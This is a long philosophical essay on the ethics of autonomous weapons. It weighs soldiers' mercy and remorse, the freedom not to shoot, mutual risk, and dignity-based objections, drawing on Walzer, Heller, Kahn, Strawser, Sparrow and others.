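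Experimenters cannot make people believe they are about to die, so real combat may well be worse. Heller adds that armies face the same limit when they train soldiers, whereas a machine needs no preparation for fear because it will never feel any. This is an advantage, but it doesn't mean the machine will make fewer mistakes. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that Heller compares real soldiers with an imagined weapon instead of with weapons as armies actually use them, including in haste and with poor data. Heller himself thinks machines may soon do better than people at sea and in the air, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city.

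Emotions may also help soldiers judge unclear situations. Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, argues this about empathy and caution, while granting that emotions can lead to revenge killings. For example, a sniper might hesitate because the figure in his sights reminds him of his daughter, and then realise that it is a child. This is plausible, but Wilson does not measure how often it happens. The argument is also about accuracy, and a machine that reliably recognised children would not need to hesitate.

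### The man holding up his trousers

Pity can also stop a soldier from killing someone he has correctly identified as an enemy. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) collects several examples, including one from George Orwell, who fought against the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. He admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also saw a man holding up his trousers as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

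In another of Walzer's examples, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy saw a German wandering in the spring sunshine, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead. Walzer stresses that the rules of war allowed them to shoot. He thinks their refusal still expressed a principle at the heart of those rules, that an enemy's life is worth as much as one's own.

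Such stories show that soldiers sometimes spare an enemy out of fellow feeling, but not how often. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall published a famous figure for how many soldiers fire their weapons, but nobody has found the data behind it. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in action in the Second World War fired, partly because ordinary people are deeply reluctant to kill. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller pointed out that Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no such count, and that an officer who had attended Marshall's interviews with troops did not remember him asking who had fired.

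Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, since soldiers also hold their fire because they are terrified, can't see a target or don't want to give away their position. On the other side, Heller says that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, but the 90 per cent in his source are American soldiers in Vietnam who shot *at* the enemy, and some of them may have aimed high.

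### Three replies on compassion

Heller gives three reasons to doubt that armies need compassionate killers. One is that the law does not require compassion. It forbids soldiers to attack civilians, or enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and a machine could obey those rules without feeling compassion. The law allows soldiers to kill any other enemy soldier at any time, even one who is sunbathing.

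Heller is right about the law, but soldiers may have moral duties that go beyond it. On many accounts, an enemy is liable to be killed only if killing him is necessary. If the soldiers at Anzio could safely have captured the German, sparing him may have been a duty rather than an act of mercy. In 2009 the ICRC tried to read a similar limit into the law, under which soldiers should use the least harmful means available even against legitimate targets. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) reports that important states and many experts rejected this.

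Heller also argues that anger and fear do far more harm than compassion does good. Compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and he cites estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of civilian deaths in America's recent wars happened because soldiers misidentified their targets. Compassion also has little influence on a bomber crew at 25,000 feet. And soldiers often kill civilians deliberately. Heller cites a list of twenty conflicts in each of which armed groups were intentionally killing more than a thousand civilians a year.

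Weighing mercy against murder requires deciding how much an enemy soldier's life counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a battalion's soldiers spare twenty enemies they could lawfully have shot, and murder five civilians in anger. Robots that obeyed the law perfectly would kill the twenty enemies and spare the five civilians. The soldiers do better only if each spared enemy's life counts for more than a quarter of a civilian's. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely differ between armies. The twenty conflicts on Heller's list are also weak evidence about anger, because killing on that scale usually takes planning and orders.

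His remaining reply is that compassion can do harm. The sergeant at Anzio was annoyed with his men because the German would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller adds that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy could lose a just war, and that the man might later have shot prisoners or murdered Jews. The German might equally have deserted the next morning. The sergeant's complaint is the most persuasive of these points, because his men could have foreseen that cost. Even if mercy was a mistake at Anzio, it would not be one when an enemy can do no further harm.

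### Killing without passion

Arkin and Heller both treat atrocity largely as a failure of self-control. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that this leaves out some of the worst killing in history, which was calm and well organised. In the Boer War, the British army swept the country for guerrillas as if on a sporting shoot, measured success by the weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and drove women and children from their homes. The Nazi camps sorted prisoners into categories and marked each category with a coloured triangle. Renic and Schwarz think that some of the same processes occur in milder forms with autonomous weapons, though they do not equate these weapons with genocide.

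They borrow their account of these processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He argued that their usual inhibitions weaken when an authority approves the killing, when routine leaves few moments for doubt, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. The American war in Vietnam illustrates all three. Commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, so units had a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and many soldiers saw anyone in loose black clothes as a potential enemy. An American medic later said that the body count had rewarded death and ruined his comrades' values.

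Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to have similar effects. Operators will defer to a machine that seems to have better information than they do. Programmers, commanders and operators will each do a small part of the work, so none of them will feel they are deciding to kill. The software will classify people by patterns in data, and nobody will have to look at them as individuals. Barack Obama described a similar change in America's drone campaign, where killing had become so easy that he felt he had to remind officials it was not target practice.

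The history shows that being calm does not make killers safe, but it is less clear that their calm caused the killing. American soldiers in Vietnam were given a terrible goal, the body count, and were also frightened and angry, so a weapon with a better goal and no anger might have killed fewer people. Technology also does not always numb the people who use it. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that many drone operators describe feeling close to the people they watch and suffering for it, which is evidence against Heller's remark that a drone's victims look like smudges on a screen.

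Their examples do suggest another way emotions restrain killing. A government that wants to wipe out a village needs people to do it, and some of them may refuse, warn the villagers or miss on purpose. With autonomous weapons, it would need far fewer willing people. Heller replies that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered it to. He points out that soldiers are much more likely to carry out criminal orders than to disobey them. But the government that gives the order also buys the weapon, so it could have the rule left out or find two officials to approve its removal.

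So the value of soldiers' emotions depends partly on their orders. When orders are lawful and humane, soldiers who disobey them often do so out of panic or revenge, and Arkin's robots could be an improvement. But soldiers who disobey criminal orders might save lives.

### The freedom not to shoot

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus defends the soldier's discretion without claiming that soldiers usually use it well. In his view, human agency in war includes the ability to refuse an order to kill. An autonomous weapon cannot refuse, and once people have launched it and given up control, they cannot revise the decision to kill.

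In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) responds to objections to his argument. One is that an enemy soldier has no right to be spared, so nothing is lost if a machine fails to spare him. Leveringhaus answers that killing can be permissible and still regrettable, and that pity is often a good reason not to do what one has a right to do. Another objection is that modern weapons removed the freedom to hold back long ago. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO pilots released their bombs from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. He replies that each pilot still had to decide whether to press the button, and that if such weapons leave little chance to reconsider, they are also more troubling than people assume.

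However, the officer who launches an autonomous drone also decides whether to press a button. Unlike Orwell, she must decide before anyone has seen the man holding up his trousers. The drone removes the chance to reconsider with a particular person in view. A rifleman has this chance, and so does a pilot watching a video feed, but a gunner shelling a map reference usually does not. Leveringhaus's argument therefore counts against replacing the rifleman or the pilot with an autonomous weapon, but much less against replacing the gunner.

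The last objection is that saving lives could matter more than keeping this freedom. Leveringhaus largely accepts it. He does not claim that autonomous weapons violate the rights of the soldiers they kill, so he can allow an army to use them if they would save enough lives. His argument only raises the number they would have to save.

Leveringhaus does not fully explain why the freedom is valuable in itself. The freedom that let Orwell hold his fire also lets another soldier shoot a prisoner. If it is valuable because soldiers use it to spare people, then its value depends on how often they do so and how often they use it to murder. One could try to keep only the freedom to spare people by letting a person veto a machine's attacks but never order one that its rules forbid. Leveringhaus objects less to a weapon that an operator can override, though he notes that in practice the operator may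 have almost no time to do so.

### What a perfectly obedient weapon would do

The lawyers Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky try to base the value of this freedom on the law. They assume that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but still object to them. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. Shany and Shereshevsky think this discretion is essential to the law, which tolerates killing as a necessity of war, not as something to maximise. Soldiers pass up many lawful killings through pity, tiredness or lack of interest. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it can find might obey every rule and still make war far bloodier than it has ever been under those rules.

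This is a serious warning about how armies might use such weapons, but it does not apply to every weapon that obeys orders. The law leaves the choice to commanders as well as to soldiers. The officer can order her drone to attack only mortars that are firing, and to ignore soldiers who are asleep or running away. If she orders it to attack every lawful target in the valley, her order causes the extra deaths.

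Shany and Shereshevsky also argue that, however many people die, it matters that the outcome stays open until the last moment, because a soldier might always decide not to shoot, even on a whim. (They link this to the dignity of the person in his sights, who can still hope; whether a machine wrongs its victim in this way is a separate question.) But openness alone cannot be what matters. An engineer could make a drone hold its fire at random in one of every hundred attacks. This would keep the outcome open until the last moment and save some lives, yet nobody would think the drone had shown mercy. Orwell's restraint seems valuable because he saw something about the man and responded to it. If so, the argument from choice depends on the value of compassion, or at least on the ability to recognise a reason for sparing someone.

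### Can an army program mercy?

Engineers could perhaps give a weapon the same restraint without the emotion, by programming it not to fire on an enemy who is alone, unarmed and unable to harm anyone in the next few minutes. Recognising such a man was once the main difficulty, but current AI models are quite good at describing a picture of a half-dressed soldier holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such weapons would weaken their case, though they note that the restraint would be programmed in advance. They also warn that a machine that learned restraint by imitating soldiers might copy their hatred and panic too.

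A rule can be more consistent than pity. Orwell spared one man, but he might have shot him if a friend had died the day before. A rule would spare everyone who met its conditions, including people who looked foreign or unpleasant to the soldier, and could save more lives than soldiers' mercy has.

But any rule will miss some cases, and the enemy could learn this one. If drones never fired at unarmed men, soldiers would use unarmed men to carry messages and shells. Human mercy is harder to exploit because the enemy can't count on it.

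Whether such a rule would be mercy depends partly on who wrote it. If the officer tells her drone to spare men who can do no harm, because she has thought about what it would mean to kill them, the restraint is arguably hers, just as the attack is hers when she tells the drone to destroy tanks. She hasn't pitied the particular man the drone spares, since she doesn't know he exists, but that probably wouldn't matter to him.

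The greater obstacle may be that armies don't want the rule. Shany and Shereshevsky found few signs that any state plans to build weapons that would not fire in some cases where the law allows it. The soldiers at Anzio could let the German go without anyone's permission, and their sergeant found out too late to stop them. To program the same restraint into a weapon, an army would have to decide in advance to give up killings that the law allows, and people who thought like the sergeant would have a say.

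## Must whoever kills feel remorse or run a risk?

Some critics of autonomous weapons think that whoever kills ought to feel remorse or be in danger, and a machine can't feel remorse and has no life to risk. If the soldiers at Anzio had shot the German, some of them might have thought about him for years, whereas a drone would have gone on to its next target. Soldiers who kill have also usually had to accept that the enemy might kill them.

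### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Anyone who hears about the accident may regret it, but the driver regrets it in a different way, because he is the one who killed the child. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. The driver's friends will tell him, correctly, that it wasn't his fault, but Williams thought people would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

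The feeling is puzzling because it resembles self-reproach, and the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks for an explanation in the way people understand themselves partly through what they have done. Killing the child is now one of the things this man has done. He may feel a need to write to the parents or help them somehow, which a passer-by who saw the accident would not feel.

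The officer who destroys the mortar in the farmyard is in a different position, because she knows the farmer will die and strikes anyway. Even if the strike is justified as the lesser evil, she owes his family something, and it would be strange if she felt nothing. Philosophers use the term *moral remainder* for what someone still owes, or rightly feels, after doing justified harm. Killing the mortar crew leaves a smaller remainder or none, although many soldiers are troubled by killing enemies too.

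If an autonomous drone makes the same strike, the farmer still dies, but the drone feels nothing. Whether this counts against using the drone depends on why remorse matters.

### Why remorse might matter

People often treat remorse as a sign that someone took a decision seriously. If the officer jokes about the strike at dinner, her colleagues may suspect that she never gave the farmer much thought. On this view the thought is what matters, and remorse is only evidence of it. That evidence is imperfect even for people, since a careless gunner may be tormented afterwards and a careful one may not. A drone would show no remorse however much or little weight its software gave the farmer's life, so engineers have to test for that weight in other ways. The remaining objection to the drone is then either a worry about accuracy, which testing might answer, or Eggert's demand that whoever decides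 should want to get the decision right.

Remorse might instead be something the killer owes to the dead. Someone who kills the farmer and feels nothing seems to treat him as if he were part of the barn. Such a duty would be a reason against delegation however accurate the drone became. But a drone cannot owe a feeling it cannot have, so the duty would have to fall on a person, and it is unclear whether a person can fulfil it for a killing that a machine chose.

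Actual remorse also cannot be a condition of permissible killing, because it comes afterwards. If the officer dies of a heart attack a minute after the strike, she never regrets the farmer's death, but that does not make the strike wrong. A critic could instead require only that the killer be capable of remorse. The sociopathic soldier whom Purves and colleagues imagine would then fail the test along with the drone, but the critic would have to explain why a capacity that the killer may never use matters to the farmer.

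A third possibility is that remorse is useful. A soldier haunted by one killing may be slower to fire the next time, and a government may be slower to start another war if its soldiers come home haunted. Nobody knows how strong these effects are. Remorse can also fade with repetition, and some people protect themselves from it by deciding that their victims deserved to die. Correcting a machine's software could partly substitute for remorse. A soldier's remorse restrains only him, but after a drone kills a farmer, engineers can correct the software in every drone the army owns, though they will do so only if somebody cares about the farmer's death.

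The restraint that risk places on governments is harder to replace. Heller rejects most objections to autonomous weapons, but he is persuaded that democracies will go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers die. He thinks critics understate the problem, because weapons that killed fewer civilians would also make democracies less reluctant to fight. He also points out that most weapons armies have developed over the past century have had the same effect.

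### Five dead civilians

In *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care*, Hereth and Evans (2023) treat a machine's lack of remorse as a kind of unfairness. In their example, an autonomous aircraft destroys a military target and kills five civilians as a side effect. The aircraft has no moral emotions, so only the dead and the people who loved them bear the moral costs. Hereth and Evans consider this unjust because those responsible for unjust harm should share its costs. They have the same worry about other military uses of AI, such as cyber warfare.

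The principle is attractive, but it applies to whoever is *responsible* for the harm. If the aircraft isn't a moral agent, it isn't responsible for anything, so it doesn't violate the principle by failing to suffer. The people who built it and sent it are responsible, and they can suffer. So the argument works only if using the aircraft lets these people escape a burden they would otherwise have borne. This is plausible in many cases. A pilot who watched the five civilians die on her screen would probably find it harder to forget them than an officer who read the number of deaths in a report.

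"Sharing" is also an odd description of remorse. If a driver pays half of his victim's hospital bill, the victim has less to pay. If a pilot lies awake thinking about the five civilians, she suffers too, but their families grieve no less. Someone who still wants her to feel remorse must have another reason. Perhaps the families would take some comfort from it, or perhaps remorse is the right response to having killed five innocent people. Both are better reasons than fairness. Compensation does move part of the cost from the victims to those who harmed them, and an army can pay it whether a pilot or a machine chose the target.

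Heller doubts that killing troubles soldiers as reliably as critics assume. He argues that in a firefight few of them think about what it means to take a life, because most are trying to survive. Some suffer later, but he cites studies in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. He also quotes two men he describes as drone pilots. One compared the work to a video game, and the other had expected killing to change his life but found it was like "squashing an ant".

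The second man was Steven Green, an American infantryman in Iraq, not a drone operator. He said this to the journalist Andrew Tilghman in early 2006, weeks before he murdered a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and her family. His remark does support Heller's claim that some soldiers kill without suffering for it, and it shows that they can do so even when close to their victims. His case also fits the idea that remorse restrains later killing, though one case proves little.

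The evidence about drone crews is mixed too. One study Heller cites found that pilots of ordinary aircraft had fewer psychiatric symptoms than drone operators, and another found no relevant difference. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, thinks the comparison with video games is misleading. He cites Peter Lee, who studied British Reaper drone crews and concluded that the crew of a jet flying low over an enemy may be more detached from him than a drone crew. Post-traumatic stress is also a poor measure of remorse, because it can come from nearly being killed, which would be enough to give infantry higher rates than drone crews. A better measure would be moral injury, the lasting distress of having done or seen something that violates one's conscience, and Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can suffer from it too.

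Even if most soldiers feel little remorse, they may still owe it, since people often fail to give what they owe. Heller's reply does show that replacing soldiers with machines would eliminate less remorse than critics suppose. The remorse soldiers do feel can ruin their lives. A conscript who killed a civilian on lawful orders may drink, lose his marriage or kill himself. If a machine could have made the same strike with the same result, sparing him this would have been a substantial benefit.

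If a driverless lorry hits a child whom no driver could have avoided, nobody lies awake afterwards because he was at the wheel. Most people would consider this a small mercy, and no one would propose putting a driver in the cab so that somebody could feel agent-regret. We can accept this and still share Williams's doubts about a driver who is too easily consoled, because those doubts concern someone who fails to respond to what he has done. Where there is no driver, no one has failed in this way. For the same reason, sparing a soldier from having to kill is different from giving him a pill so that he can kill without minding.

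The comparison is limited because nobody sends a lorry out to kill. When an autonomous weapon kills the farmer, the officer who launched it still ought to be troubled by the death.

### Can the officer or the public feel it instead?

Heller sees no reason to think that people who activate autonomous weapons fail to grasp the seriousness of what they are doing. They may feel less than a soldier who kills at close range or a pilot who watches on video, but he regards this as a difference of degree. They might even feel a special burden because the weapon is so powerful.

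Agent-regret fits the officer's case because someone can feel it without being at fault or intending the harm. If she tested her drone properly and it still mistook the farmer's drainpipe for a mortar, her position is close to the lorry driver's. She may have more to regret than he does, because she sent out a weapon and he was only driving to work. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) describes "moral enmeshment" when people fight in teams with autonomous weapons, and an officer may well feel entangled in a death even though she did not pick the victim.

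But an officer can feel remorse for a death only if she knows about it. A lorry driver who runs over a child sees the child, whereas the officer may learn only that her drone fired four times. An army that wanted its officers to feel remorse for such killings would have to find out who died and tell them. Even then, a pilot may remember each person he has killed, but an officer who launches three hundred drones in a month can hardly mourn their victims one by one. She also shares the work with programmers and commanders. Ten people could in principle all feel full remorse for the same death, but each of them may think that one of the others caused it.

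Perhaps the public should bear the remorse, since the officer acts for her country. The legal scholar Paul Kahn (2015), in *War Between Corporate Subjects*, describes war as a conflict between states in which a soldier's acts are not his alone. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* mentions David Enoch's suggestion that people often feel something like agent-regret when their country does something morally heinous.

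A massacre may affect a whole country like this, but the death of one farmer in a justified strike probably won't, because almost nobody will hear of it, and those who do will mostly regret it as spectators. The public is better placed to pay compensation. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* considers whether tort law, under which people pay for harm they have caused, and restorative justice, which often brings them together with those they harmed, could help people respond to faultless accidents without blaming anyone. A state can compensate the farmer's widow out of taxes and apologise in its own name, but only a person can visit her and listen, and the officer is the obvious person to do it. If the officer does, the family can still get much of what they could have asked of a human pilot. The loss is greatest where armies launch so many weapons, and examine the results so little, that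 no officer could do this.

### Must a soldier be in danger?

Soldiers run a risk before and during the killing, so running one could be a condition of permissible killing in a way that feeling remorse afterwards cannot.

Kahn made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), and Kaempf sets out the reasoning at length in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*. A conscript has usually done nothing to deserve death. He did not start the war, and he fights because his government ordered him to. This makes it hard to see why an enemy conscript, who is just as innocent, may kill him. On this view, he may do so because each threatens the other, so each kills in self-defence. This would also explain why neither may kill civilians or prisoners, who threaten nobody.

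An army that can kill without risk to itself loses this justification. Kahn concluded that war without mutual risk must become policing, with different rules about when to shoot and different institutions to control the decision. Soldiers may kill a man merely for belonging to the enemy army, but police officers need more than gang membership to justify killing someone.

Kaempf requires only that both sides face some real danger in the war as a whole. The fight need not be fair, since every army looks for an advantage. The American air war over Kosovo in 1999 still fails his standard, because no American died in combat.

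Kahn's argument applies to anyone who kills without personal risk, whether or not a machine makes the choice. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada and a sailor who fires a cruise missile at a city hundreds of miles away are as safe as an officer who releases an autonomous drone. If mutual risk is necessary, all three kill without justification. Heller objects that most killing in present wars would then be as unethical as killing by autonomous weapons. Kahn could accept this, because he was criticising the way America already fought. But someone who accepts piloted drones and cruise missiles cannot use his argument against autonomous weapons alone.

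Kahn's condition would also permit some autonomous killing. If the officer launches her drone from a trench that the mortar crew are shelling, she and the crew threaten each other, which meets the condition even though the drone picks its own target. A ship's crew who switch on the Phalanx gun with enemy aircraft overhead also meet it.

There is also reason to doubt that mutual risk is necessary at all. The mortar crew seem liable to be killed simply because they are shelling the town. Few would say the officer must first stand where they can hit her, just as a police marksman may shoot a hostage-taker who is unaware of him. Kahn can answer that the marksman is policing, which Kahn recommends to armies that run no risk. His view then matters most for enemies who are not currently threatening anyone, such as cooks asleep in a barracks far from the front. A state whose soldiers and citizens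 are all out of reach has a weaker reason to kill those cooks than a state fighting for survival. This is a sound reason for restraint by rich armies, which are likely to own the best autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to their missiles.

### The case against needless risk

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued the opposite, that armies fighting for a just cause have a *duty* to use uncrewed aircraft when these do the job as well. He inferred this from his *principle of unnecessary risk*, which Olsthoorn quotes. Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Exceptions apply when the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot, or when the safer means would be unjust or make the world worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics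 of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing drones as a further step in a long history of moving warriors away from their enemies.

The principle is hard to deny when the risk achieves nothing. An officer who sent a pilot over the farmyard to give the mortar crew a chance to shoot him down would wrong the pilot. But the principle supports remote control much more than autonomy, because the pilot in Nevada is already safe and letting the drone choose its own targets would make him no safer. Autonomy protects soldiers mainly where pilots have to work close to the front, or where the enemy jams the radio link and the army would otherwise have to send people. Strawser also makes an exception for unjust means, so someone who thinks it unjust to let a machine choose can accept his principle in full.

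Soldiers can also protect civilians by accepting risk. Walzer describes Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into cellars in France in case Germans were hiding there. Richards worried that the cellars might hold civilians, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans inside could have come out shooting. Walzer thinks Richards was right. He argues that not intending civilian deaths is too easy, and that soldiers must also try to prevent them, accepting some danger to themselves if necessary. For Walzer, whether they accept that danger is the best test of whether they are serious about protecting civilians.

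A robot could shout the same warning, or go down into the cellar and look, and at worst the army would lose a robot. Olsthoorn makes a similar point about drones, which can fly lower and slower than crewed aircraft and so give their operators a better view. If using a crewed aircraft would endanger both the pilot and the people below, an army that chose it would be risking their lives to prove its own courage. Running a risk, like feeling remorse, is a sign of taking killing seriously, but there is little reason to insist on the risk when it no longer protects anyone.

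Armies do not always use their safety in this way. In Kosovo, NATO lost nobody to enemy action, while about 500 civilians died. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, but that this would have put them in greater danger. Flying higher to protect the pilots therefore put people on the ground at greater risk.

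Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and they argue that some will do so. The number of deaths alone doesn't settle whether a redistribution is fair. Suppose four soldiers and six civilians would die if soldiers cleared a town. If robots cleared it instead and killed five civilians, both groups would be better off. If the robots killed eight civilians, the total would still fall from ten to eight, but only because the danger had moved from people who carry weapons to people who don't. An army could not justify that to the civilians by pointing to the total, unless perhaps it was rescuing them from something worse.

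Killing without risk may also make it harder to reconcile with enemies. Heller discusses an argument by Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn that an army which fights without honour can arouse such hatred that peace becomes impossible, and that honour requires someone to risk sacrifice. He replies that soldiers can fight honourably by obeying the law, without being ready to die. He may be right about honour, but enemies can be angry even if their view of honour is mistaken. Olsthoorn reports that people in parts of Pakistan regarded American drone strikes as cowardly, though the drones all had human pilots, and that a Taliban commander claimed each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, mostly from the victims' families. The commander had reason to exaggerate, and the families may have cared more about their dead than about the pilot's safety.

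### Machines that could feel remorse

Engineers might one day answer the objection about remorse by building a weapon that feels it. Hereth and Evans see two problems with this. Armies use machines partly to put fewer people at risk, and a machine with feelings would be one more individual the war could harm. If armies instead rarely use autonomous weapons, more of their soldiers may die and they may not achieve their aims.

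Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, describe a similar difficulty for AI in general. Machines without empathy and other mental capacities may be unable to make moral decisions well. This becomes less of a worry as machines come closer to having these capacities, but people then have to ask whether it is permissible to create servants that have moral standing.

Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, applies the dilemma to weapons and concludes that states should strictly prohibit them. If a machine lacks capacities very like a human being's, it cannot make moral judgements as people do and should not choose whom to kill. If it has them, he thinks creating it solely to send it to war would be cruel. He assumes that a machine with everything else it needs to be morally responsible would also be conscious, partly because people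 draw on their own experience when they share someone's grief or joy.

States already send conscious beings to war, including conscripts who would rather stay at home, so Zárdai's second claim needs some defence. The best defence is that a conscript was not made for the war. He had a life before it and may have one afterwards. An army that manufactured a mind for combat would be responsible for creating it as well as for ordering it to fight. Engineers could design the mind to want to fight, but its consent would then be worth very little, because they would have produced it.

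An army that built a machine to feel remorse could at least keep it out of danger by housing it in a bunker and letting it control drones by radio. But the army would still have created a being to suffer over killings that its officers ordered. If that suffering is bad enough to be worth sparing a soldier, giving it to a machine that feels it just as keenly is no better.

One way out of the dilemma is to deny that judgement requires feeling. A machine might weigh the farmer's life as carefully as a good officer would, without being conscious. If Zárdai is wrong to assume otherwise, armies could send it to war without cruelty. This would satisfy someone who valued remorse only as evidence of careful judgement or as a restraint on later killing, since engineers could perhaps build a machine with the judgement and the restraint but no remorse. Someone who believes that the killer owes remorse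 to the dead would still object, because a machine that feels nothing can only imitate it. That critic still faces the dilemma, unless the officer who launched the weapon can feel the remorse herself.

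## Is it a further wrong to be killed by a machine?

A soldier whom the enemy may kill still has rights. The enemy may not torture him, shoot him after he has surrendered or mutilate his body. Some critics of autonomous weapons think he also has a right to have a person, not a machine, decide whether to kill him. If so, the officer wrongs the mortar crew by sending her drone, even though they are liable to be killed and a pilot would have killed them just as quickly.

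Critics usually base this complaint on human dignity, the worth that everyone has simply as a person. Human Rights Watch (2025) told a United Nations meeting that autonomous weapons would kill without being able to understand the value of a life, and would reduce people to data points. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advise campaigners to put dignity first. They point out that an argument about civilian safety suggests that machines may attack soldiers as long as no civilian gets hurt.

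### Morality and mortality

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns made the best-known version of the argument in a 2013 report to the United Nations, when he was its expert on unlawful killings. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He considered this objection overriding, because if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, saving lives cannot justify it.

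Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, adds that anyone who programs or launches such a weapon decides to kill in advance, based on imagined situations. He compares this to a law that requires judges to impose the death penalty on everyone convicted of a certain crime. Many lawyers think such laws violate the right to life, because a judge should consider whether the particular defendant has to die. Heyns also doubts that people would accept a computer as a criminal judge, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human judge's.

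The comparison with a trial is weaker in war, because a judge has the prisoner in custody and can jail him instead of having him killed, while a soldier may kill an enemy for the uniform he is wearing, without asking anything else about him. Heller points out that the law of war relies mostly on such visible signs. A man in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and if he wants to surrender, the law protects him only once he shows it, for example by raising his hands. So a rifleman who does no more than the law requires also reduces his enemy to a few data points.

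Heyns could answer that the rifleman can at least consider more than the uniform. But he does not always require this. He writes that every decision to use deadly force crosses a new threshold, because each life is unique, yet he also accepts that a person may deliberate at some point in the process rather than before each shot. If the officer's deliberation before the launch is enough, her drone may pass his test.

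### Respect between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject". Soldiers can do this even while shooting at an enemy, if they acknowledge what makes him a legitimate target and would otherwise leave him alone. Sparrow suggests that when a machine picks the target, this relation between people seems to be missing, because in a sense nobody decides that the person should die.

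Sparrow sees that this argument skips a step. If the drone is only a tool, the relation holds between the officer and the crew. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away. When she launches the drone, it isn't yet settled who will die, but that doesn't seem to matter either, since a mine kills whoever steps on it.

Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Societies differ over what counts as desecrating a corpse, but once people regard an act as desecration, doing it to an enemy's body expresses contempt for him. He thinks the public's hostility to killer robots shows that people already see sending one as expressing similar contempt, as if the enemy were vermin. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than many critics would like, but thinks it can still support a treaty.

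The comparison with corpses shows that a convention can create a real wrong. But people who desecrate a corpse usually mean to insult the dead man or his side, whereas the officer may have chosen the drone because it is accurate. People may also dislike killer robots mainly because they expect the robots to make mistakes. Conventions can also change, and if soldiers came to think of drones as they now think of artillery, sending one would no longer be an insult. The argument therefore cannot support the permanent barrier that Heyns wanted.

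### What soldiers may have agreed to

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, think Sparrow misreads Nagel. On their reading, Nagel cared about why someone becomes a target. Attacking a man because he took up arms respects a choice he made, while attacking him because of his ethnicity does not, and a machine could distinguish the two cases. But they agree with Sparrow that machine killing is disrespectful, and they offer a different explanation of why.

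They start from the traditional view that ordinary soldiers on both sides of a war may kill one another. Normally each of us has a right against everybody else not to be killed. On their account, a soldier who enlists gives up this right, but only towards enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and those soldiers give up the same right towards him. A civilian who shot him would still wrong him. The argument then runs as follows:

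1. A soldier can give up this right only to someone who can have duties, since he is allowing that person to choose whether to kill him.
2. To have duties of this kind, one must be able to understand moral reasons, including the value of a human life.
3. A machine cannot understand the value of a human life.
4. So soldiers have not given up to machines their right not to be attacked.
5. An officer cannot pass her own permission to attack on to a machine.
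6. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against soldiers breaks the terms on which soldiers may kill one another, and wrongs the people it kills.

No soldier has signed such an agreement, and Skerker and colleagues claim only that we can *model* soldiers as accepting it. They argue that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries, and that the arrangement lets each army protect its own people while sparing soldiers needless suffering. They apply the model to volunteers who serve reasonably just states and leave conscripts for later work. This excludes a great many soldiers, perhaps including the mortar crew.

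Many philosophers would also say the crew are liable to be killed because they are shelling a town, whatever they agreed to. A man who attacks a stranger in an alley cannot complain that a guard dog stopped him instead of its owner. One can lose a right against some people and keep it against others, as a murderer may be liable to punishment by a court but not by a mob. But we usually think anyone may defend the victim of an attack, so it is unclear why the attacker would keep his right against a machine.

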